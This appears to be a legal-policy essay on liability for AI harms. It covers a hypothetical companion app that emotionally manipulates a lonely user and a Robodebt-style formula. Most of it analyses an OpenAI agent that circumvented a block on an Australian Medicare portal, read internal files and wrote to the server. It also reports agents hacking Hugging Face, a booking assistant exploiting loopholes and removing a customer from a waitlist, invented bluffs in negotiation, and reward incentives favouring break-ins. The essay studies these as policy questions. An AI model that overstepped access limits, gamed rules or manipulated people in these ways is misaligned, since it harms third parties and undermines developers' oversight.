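Suppose a company launches a companion app in Lithuania in January 2027 and advertises it to people who find it hard to make friends. Rasa, a shy 19-year-old, uses the free version for hours every day. In March an update makes the app's messages more affectionate. When she tries to log off, she gets messages about how lonely the app will be, and its replies often include the claim that her sister doesn't understand her. By June she has stopped seeing her family and lost her job, and a psychiatrist diagnoses severe depression. She has lost €9,000 in wages and paid €4,000 for treatment.

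The app is a product, though the company will probably argue that Rasa's complaint is about information. Her depression counts as damage because the Directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Loneliness or distress alone would not be enough. She can claim the €13,000 and, as far as Lithuanian law allows, compensation for her suffering.

To show a defect, she can argue that people who struggle to make friends are entitled to expect that the app won't discourage them from seeing the friends and relatives they have. The company might reply that users enjoy an affectionate companion. That is a fair reason for the app to be affectionate, but it doesn't justify the app pleading with users who want to leave.

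Rasa submits her conversations and medical records, and the court orders the company to produce its tests of the March update. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. If it complies and the tests show that the app discouraged users from leaving in 30 percent of long conversations, the results would be strong evidence of a defect.

Causation is harder to prove because researchers have not established that depression is typical of this defect, so Rasa probably needs the presumption for excessively difficult cases. Her records might show that she was managing well until March and got worse as her conversations grew longer. The company might show that she had been depressed before, or that her job was already ending.

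Several other defenses would fail. The company can't rely on the app having been safe in January, because its own update changed it. A clause in the terms of use that excludes liability has no effect. The company owes the full amount even if a colleague's cruel remark also contributed to Rasa's illness, because another person's act does not reduce its liability. A court could reduce the award if Rasa had been at fault, but using a companion app for companionship is hardly careless. The company also couldn't plausibly claim that the danger was undiscoverable, since it had its own test results.

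If another firm supplied a defective language model, Rasa could claim the whole sum from either firm. This would help her if the app maker went bankrupt. If neither firm could pay, Lithuania could compensate her from a special fund, but the Directive does not require the country to have one.

A child harmed by a chatbot might soon have an easier claim. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), from a liberal group in the European Parliament, describes a proposed law, the KIDS Act, that would require companies to keep children away from chatbot features that imitate personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. If this became a mandatory safety rule, a child who proved a breach could probably rely on the presumption that the product was defective.

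### The same test applied to a benefits formula

Suppose a European welfare agency used a formula like Robodebt's and sent a woman a false debt of €6,435. The program is software, and it was wrong about most of the people it assessed. But the Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and she has lost only money. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, a financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to property. The preamble excludes such losses, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy, which leaves compensation for them to other laws.

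The same exclusion applies to AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses someone's money.

A recipient who became clinically depressed would have suffered damage that the Directive covers, but might have nobody to sue under it. The Directive imposes liability on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, but not on an organization that merely uses a product on people. An agency that writes its own program can count as a manufacturer, but only if its first use of the program is in the course of a commercial activity. Collecting welfare debts probably doesn't qualify as commercial, because it is an exercise of state power.

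If the agency bought the program from a contractor, the sale would be commercial even though taxpayers paid for it. The depressed recipient could then sue the contractor, and the agency's decision to send the letter would not reduce the contractor's liability. She would still have to show that the program lacked the safety people may expect, a test that seems poorly suited to errors in calculating debts. The contractor could also argue that it had delivered exactly the formula the agency ordered.

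Most victims of such a formula would therefore have to rely on other law. They could ask a court to declare the debts unlawful, as Robodebt's victims did, and reclaim what they had paid. The Directive does not restrict those claims or make them easier.

### Why the fault-based directive failed

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining cases. It would have kept each country's fault-based rules but made fault easier to establish. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The proposal covered organizations that use AI as well as those that make it, and it was not limited to the types of damage listed in the Product Liability Directive. However, a fixed formula like Robodebt's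 would probably not have counted as AI.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

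Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) criticized the proposal from the other side. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, they called its focus on fault inadequate for systems that behave unpredictably and wanted the EU to move toward strict liability instead.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. The Product Liability Directive already treats defective AI much like a defective charger, so the comparison is not quite an argument for new rules. She argues more convincingly for covering harm that AI causes during development and testing, before a company has released any product.

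Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act works mainly by regulating companies and fining them. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, told Soares's outlet that fines can punish a violation without compensating the victims. He is right, and Kokalari's reply does not address his point. The Commission has said it will assess whether a new proposal is warranted.

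### Whether liability for AI should be strict

Supporters of strict liability argue that it gives companies a reason to prevent harm that regulators failed to predict. Noto La Diega and Bezerra think this matters more as AI becomes more autonomous, because the AI Act depends on assessing risks in advance. Strict liability should also make companies consider how widely to offer a risky service. The Directive achieves this only in part, because companies do not have to pay for harm caused by products that are not defective.

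The simpler argument is that an injured user needs compensation whether or not an engineer was careless, and the company can spread the cost among its customers. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, add that if nobody could have prevented a harm, those who benefit from the technology may still be the right people to pay. They also show how requiring a defect can leave victims without a claim, for example if a drone works exactly as its maker intended but damages something on the ground when it lands suddenly to avoid an airliner. One of their suggestions is to presume everyone involved with a technology liable unless they prove that they had no duty of care. This would cover the health service that bought the prescription program. It would also leave many minor contributors with expensive lawsuits to defend, and Custers and colleagues accept that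 their approach might discourage innovation.

Insurance can make the cost manageable, but software is awkward to insure because one bad update can injure many customers at once. Suppose 100,000 customers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of injury in a year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 150. If instead there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a bad update injures all of them, the average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer could face 100,000 at once and go bankrupt. It would probably charge more or cover only part of the risk. The Directive requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on whether companies can get product liability insurance.

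Small firms are the most exposed to this liability. Januschewsky, an Austrian consultant who is about to test his first app for other people, thinks the Directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. A small company that supplies a component can get the larger manufacturer to agree not to reclaim damages from it, but that agreement doesn't affect the injured person's rights. This is a sensible compromise, though it doesn't help someone who sells an app directly. Exempting small firms altogether would be worse, because one developer can now reach millions of people and a large company could move its riskiest products into a small one.

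Opponents also worry that strict liability will discourage useful inventions. If a company stops selling an app because it would have to pay for the harm, the app may simply have done more harm than good. But a company that develops a new kind of product often creates benefits it can't charge for, since competitors copy its successes and learn from its mistakes. If it has to pay for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit, it may give up a product that was worth having. This is a good reason to subsidize research, but not to make Rasa pay for her treatment.

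## An AI agent that entered a government health portal: what changes when a system chooses its means

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody at OpenAI had told it to break in. Unlike Robodebt's formula, the social media feeds and the chatbots, the agent chose how to carry out its task.

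Emails released in parliament show the order of events, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the government's health statistics institute. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures. The portal blocked its access to certain information, and the agent found a way around the block. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

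The direct harm was minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, which have since become public. The case is therefore a better test of who must answer for an agent's conduct than of who should pay for an injury. The question of who was responsible would have been the same if the agent had copied 10,000 patients' records, though the harm could have been much greater.

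### The delay and the apology

OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, during testing, and OpenAI began to review earlier runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. On September 10, 29 days later, the team emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

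OpenAI apologized for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also said that the model was an internal one without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he promised to notify victims immediately, monitor training more closely and review tests going back to November 2025.

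Blame for the delay is straightforward, because no machine chose to wait 29 days or to use a public mailbox. The company had many old runs to check, but Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". A manager at Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days. Blame for the breach itself is harder to assign.

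### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The obvious charge would be unauthorized access to restricted data. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that a person caused the access, intended to cause it and knew it was unauthorized.

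The engineers who started the run arguably caused the access, but apparently none of them intended it, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it until weeks later. If the engineers had told the agent to break in, the case would be easy, because the agent would have been their tool. The agent's conduct looks purposeful, because it got around a refusal, but a court cannot try it. As the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age, an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge in law.

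The Code's special rules for companies help only a little. A prosecutor can prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offense, which might apply to a developer that ignored repeated break-ins. However, an employee, agent or officer must still have committed the physical act, and "agent" probably means a person with authority to act for the company, not software. It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

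Parliament could remove the requirement of intent, but this protects people who open private pages by accident. Without it, someone who followed a faulty link might be a criminal. The requirement works badly here because the company can truthfully say that it entered the portal by accident, even though its agent did not.

### Tool, employee or deliberate act

A court could attribute the agent's conduct to OpenAI by treating the agent as a tool, by treating it like an employee, or by treating the company as if it had intended the breach.

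If the agent is a tool, its apparent purposes don't matter, only whether OpenAI was careful with it. Walsh suggested simply disconnecting the computer from the internet. An agent learning to do research online needs web pages, but a developer could give it saved copies, restrict it to approved sites, or stop a run when a site refuses access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute began building network controls and real-time monitoring after an incident in its own tests. The lack of safeguards is a poor excuse for OpenAI. Researchers may have good reasons to study a model without safeguards, but those are also reasons to keep it away from other people's computers. Uber made a similar mistake when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and kept driving the car on public roads.

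The drawback of treating the agent as a tool is that the victim has to prove the company was careless. A company that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even if its agent did something for which a human researcher would go to prison.

Vicarious liability avoids this problem, because an employer has to pay for its employees' wrongs however carefully it chose and trained them. Gervais and Nay favor this approach and think a company that gives an agent more discretion should bear more of the risk, just as an employer does when it gives a worker broader duties. If a company told an agent to find an answer by whatever means seemed best, almost anything the agent did to find it would be part of its job.

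In the English case Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus, which overturned. His employer had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he did this in the course of doing its business. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" would be no better a defense than those instructions, because the agent was looking for the statistics it had been set to find.

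The comparison with employees is inexact because vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. A court could get around this by asking whether a human researcher who did the same thing would have been liable. It would also have to decide who the employer is. OpenAI built and ran the Medicare agent, but suppose a hospital rented an agent to compare prices and the agent broke into a competitor's accounts. The hospital set the task, while the developer's training shaped how the agent carried it out. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts often look at which firm controlled how the worker did the job. Here the hospital and the developer each had some of that control, so it would be fair to let the victim claim from either and let the two firms divide the cost by contract.

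A human researcher who hits a locked page has her own reasons to stop, including her conscience and the prospect of a criminal record. An agent has no such reasons unless somebody has trained them into it, so the company has to supply all the restraint, which also strengthens the case for holding the company liable.

The most far-reaching approach is to impute intent to the company, perhaps starting from Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. In criminal law, imputing intent would unjustly treat a company that ordered a break-in the same as one whose agent broke in despite excellent safeguards. In a claim for compensation, it would add little to vicarious liability except a stronger argument for punitive damages. Vicarious liability is the best of the three approaches for compensating victims, and punishment should depend on what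 people at the company knew and did.

### Intent as a legal device

Gervais and Nay defend a more careful way of imputing intent. They argue that intent in law has always been more than a report of what someone was thinking. Judges use it to decide whether an act has legal effect, how much blame someone deserves and when stricter duties should apply. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a Virginia case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing to them what their employees knew and intended.

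If intent is a legal device, a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for one purpose and not for another. It might do so when enforcing a contract the agent negotiated, but not in a criminal trial. Either way, people and companies bear the responsibility, never the agent. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when treating an agent's conduct as intentional is justified.

| Factor | What makes the case stronger | The Medicare agent |
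|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chose means that nobody specified | Strong: nobody told it to break in |
| Goal persistence | It adapted to obstacles and kept the same objective | Strong: it carried on after refusals |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design led people to trust it | Absent: the agency didn't know it was there |
| Opacity | Nobody can fully explain its behavior | Unclear: OpenAI could reconstruct what it did, but perhaps not why |
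| Deployment context | The setting is high-risk or the people are vulnerable | Mixed: a health service, but only aggregate statistics |

The factors have no weights, so they don't settle a case where two are strongly present and one is absent. Opacity also seems out of place among them, because it is not a sign of purpose. Passengers may not know why a lift stopped between floors, but that is no reason to think it meant to. Opacity is a good reason to make a company explain itself, or to let a court draw conclusions against it if it can't. Gervais and Nay recommend the latter.

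Two experiments support the first two factors. In one, an agent had to build a small web service with password protection while the researchers introduced faults, such as missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It almost never just repeated a command that had failed, and it did best when all four types of fault occurred together, because it then abandoned its original approach and devised another. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times and always reached agreement. They often invented budget limits and other constraints, although their instructions did not mention bluffing.

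These results are useful but narrow. Fifty trials without a change of goal are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, and all fifty used the same task. More importantly, a good programmer ought to work around the kinds of faults used in the first experiment. Getting past a permission error is ordinary repair work on your own machine, but it may be a crime on someone else's. The experiment showed that the agent persisted, but did not test whether it would respect a refusal from an outsider. The bluffing is closer to misconduct, though many human negotiators also bluff.

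### Predicting the kind of misconduct but not the act

An agent's acts are much harder to predict than Robodebt's false debts, which anyone who understood the formula could calculate in advance. If an agent takes 20 steps and has five plausible options at each, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences (5²⁰). An engineer at OpenAI could not have known that a question about medical spending would lead the agent into the files of an Australian statistics portal.

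But the general kind of misconduct gets easier to predict as agents get better at reaching their goals. Suppose a developer trains an agent by giving it one point for each correct answer. The agent finds the answer 20 percent of the time with permitted methods and 60 percent of the time by getting around access controls. These figures are invented, but training will strengthen the forbidden method whenever it works better and the score counts only answers. If the developer takes away a point for each break-in it catches, and catches 30 percent of them, the forbidden method still averages 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 for permitted methods. The developer would have to catch more than 40 percent of break-ins, or impose a larger penalty, for permitted methods to score higher.

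A developer should expect some agents to treat a refusal as an obstacle to overcome, although it can't predict where or how. Dana McKay, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the Medicare agent misaligned, because developers program these models to overcome obstacles. She is right that the breach came from a trait developers want, but they want it within limits, and a model that ignores those limits is misaligned in the usual sense of the word.

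The number of runs matters too. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and the company notified dozens of outside organizations about what its models had done. At that scale, misconduct that is very unlikely in any one run is almost certain to happen in some runs, just as a platform with millions of users is almost certain to harm somebody.

The same pattern appears in trivial cases. In August, an AI assistant trying to book gym classes altered an Australian booking system so that it could reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, used the story to illustrate its guidance on agents, in which it warns that they may find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective (ASD, 2026). Nobody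 would have predicted that the assistant would remove a customer from a waiting list, but the removal fits the general warning about loopholes quite well.

### Whether known persistence amounts to recklessness

Gervais and Nay argue that evidence of persistence is moving companies from negligence towards recklessness. As researchers document how agents keep pursuing their goals, companies that release them into high-risk settings without proper safeguards can less credibly claim they were unaware of the danger. Gervais and Nay expect courts to review more of these decisions for recklessness and perhaps reserve negligence for new industries and capabilities, where nobody has documented the risks yet.

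The argument skips some steps. Under its definition, recklessness requires that the defendant was actually aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A published experiment shows what a careful company would know, which is the test for negligence. It proves recklessness only if someone at the company read it or knew the same thing from elsewhere. A company can also know that agents persist without knowing that they break into other people's systems. Persistence is most of what makes an agent useful, so if awareness of it were enough, every company that sold a good agent would meet the awareness requirement for recklessness.

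Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. A company that knows how its agents misbehave, and responds by isolating them, monitoring them and stopping them early, deserves less blame than a rival that knows less because it never tested its agents. Better evidence about agents therefore makes recklessness easier to prove only against companies that do too little in response.

A company's own records are much stronger evidence than a law professor's experiment, and OpenAI's records include at least one early warning. Its 2024 *o1 System Card* describes a test in which a model had to break into a practice target that had failed to start. The model found a way into the system hosting the test and got the answer from there. OpenAI treated this as an example of a model pursuing its goal by unexpected means. The episode shows that OpenAI knew its models could go around an obstacle,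 but since nobody outside the company was affected, it doesn't show that OpenAI expected them to enter a government's computers.

Most of the other public warnings came after the June incident, so they don't affect how it should be judged. The attack on Hugging Face was in July, and both the Australian warning and Axios' report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked real organizations during testing appeared in August. On the public evidence, OpenAI was probably negligent in June, because it gave internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards and did not detect a break-in for almost two months. A finding of recklessness would need internal documents showing that someone had seen the danger to outsiders and carried on. If the same thing happened today under the same conditions, Gervais and Nay's argument would succeed easily.

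They add that a company that refuses to test an opaque system may be wilfully blind. This description fits a developer that suspects its agents are breaking in and doesn't read the logs. A developer that has never suspected this isn't wilfully blind, though it may still be careless in not reading the logs.

### Whether the agent itself could be to blame

If the agent chose to get around the refusal, perhaps it deserves some of the blame. The philosopher Christian List takes this possibility seriously in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He points out that we already live with powerful nonhuman agents, namely corporations and states. A corporation can have goals, form judgments and act on them in ways that can't be explained by any one employee's wishes alone, and many people think it can deserve blame. If so, something doesn't have to be a living thing to deserve blame, and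 an AI system might one day deserve it too.

List and Philip Pettit's earlier book *Group Agency* (2011) sets out conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Many philosophers would add that whoever we blame must be able to answer for what they did.

The agent faced a choice of the right kind, though a minor one. It is less clear whether it understood the choice. Today's language models can explain very well why people shouldn't break into computers. But someone who understands a reason must also be able to act on it, and a model might write a good essay on privacy in one run and ignore a refusal in the next.

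Control is easier to test in software than in people because we can rerun software under the same conditions. OpenAI could run the same model on the same task a thousand times and, in half the runs, add an instruction to respect every refusal. If the agent nearly always stopped with the instruction and rarely stopped without it, then it could have stopped, and the fault would lie mainly with whoever left the instruction out. If it went ahead in both halves, it would either lack the control that blame requires or be indifferent to the reason to stop.

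The agent does worst on answering for its conduct. The run ended in June. If OpenAI started a new copy of the model and asked about the portal, the copy would know nothing about the run unless someone showed it the records. It would probably write a good apology or an equally good defense, depending on which it was asked for. A corporation, by contrast, keeps files, has officers who can speak for it, and can change its policies and pay for damage. Kwon could apologize in October for what the model did in June, and Australians can hold OpenAI to his promises next year.

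A critic of List might say that blaming something that can't feel blame is pointless, as Sparrow argued about punishing weapons. Corporations don't feel anything either, but they consist of people who do, and a public scandal affects a company partly because its staff are ashamed or frightened. An AI agent has no staff, which weakens the comparison but perhaps doesn't defeat it. If an agent had a lasting memory, understood criticism and reliably behaved better because of it, blaming it would achieve much of what blame is for, whether or not it suffered.

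Blaming the Medicare agent would probably be a mistake, mainly because it could not answer for anything it did. Even if a later agent could rightly be blamed, its developer would be no less to blame. List's practical proposal doesn't require settling whether such agents can be blamed. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents, or if someone else has agreed to take on the liability. Since nobody knows how to certify a moral agent, regulators should require someone to accept liability.

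### The case for and against legal personhood

Legal personhood is different from moral blame. A company is a legal person because the law lets it own property, make contracts and appear in court, whether or not anyone believes it has a soul. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause.

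The best argument for making AI agents legal persons concerns agents with no identifiable owner. Suppose someone copies an agent onto rented computers, pays the rent in advance and disappears. If the agent goes on trading and defrauds a pensioner, she has nobody to sue, but she could sue the agent if it were a legal person with its own money or insurance. Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, whose work Gervais and Nay discuss, regard personhood as just a bundle of legal rules. On that view, a legislature could allow people to sue an agent without giving it the right to free speech or a vote.

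Gervais and Nay oppose personhood. Their strongest reason is that developers could use it to evade liability. A developer could register each agent as a person, give it $100,000 and keep the profits. If one agent caused $2 million in damage, the victims would recover only 5% of their losses. Personhood would also be hard to apply to software that can run as a thousand copies in the morning and none by evening. A fine would not deter an agent unless somebody had trained it to avoid losing money, and in that case it would be better to fine whoever trained it.

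The rules on dangerous animals can make a keeper liable for what a tiger does, even though the tiger has a will of its own, and they do so without treating it as a legal person. Gervais and Nay point out that liability is more appropriate for AI because an agent's objectives come from choices made by identifiable people, whereas nobody designs a tiger.

Their approach has a weakness, which they mention but don't fully address. Under the law of several American states, an AI system can run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company deploys an agent that harms someone, the agent's employer is a shell company run by another AI system. Compulsory insurance would help more than personhood. A state could refuse to register any company run by software unless an insurer or a human guarantor had agreed to pay for the damage it caused. The pensioner would then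 have someone to claim from, and the insurer would have a reason to ask what the agent was allowed to do.

### Making developers answer for unintended acts

Australia's government announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach security and safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The rules would apply at every stage of development, so they could cover a model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The European Union's Product Liability Directive would not have covered that model because it was never on sale.

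The government is also considering a criminal offense of "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

Britain adopted a similar offense for bribery in 2010. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any director knew. An offense like this for AI agents would solve much of the problem with computer-crime law, since a company could no longer escape liability by showing that it had not intended the break-in. It would be harder to draft than the bribery offense, because someone who pays a bribe commits a crime with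 a guilty mind, whereas an agent commits no crime. Parliament would therefore have to define "harmful conduct" without relying on intent. One way is to ask whether the act would have been an offense if a person had done it deliberately.

Legal academics quoted in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* welcomed the plan but expected problems. Michael Duffy of Monash University thought it would be difficult to prove fault and work out which harms were foreseeable. This will be less difficult if courts ask only whether the company could foresee the kind of harm, not the particular website. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expected civil penalties to be more useful than criminal ones. He drew a comparison with workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal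 charges. That division seems right for the Medicare breach, which on the public evidence calls for a civil penalty but not a criminal conviction.

American proposals also focus on developers. Iowa, one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, has made a claim over the company's testing of agents. Testing is a sensible target because people decide how to do it, and a court can judge those decisions without guessing at a machine's purposes. Iowa would still have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people in Iowa, which a break-in in Australia does not establish.

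The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the final text imposed this liability regardless of care, the owner of a hacked website would only have to show what the agent did and the losses it caused. If it exempted developers who took reasonable precautions, the owner would again have to argue about how well the company had tested its agent, and the company would have most of the evidence.
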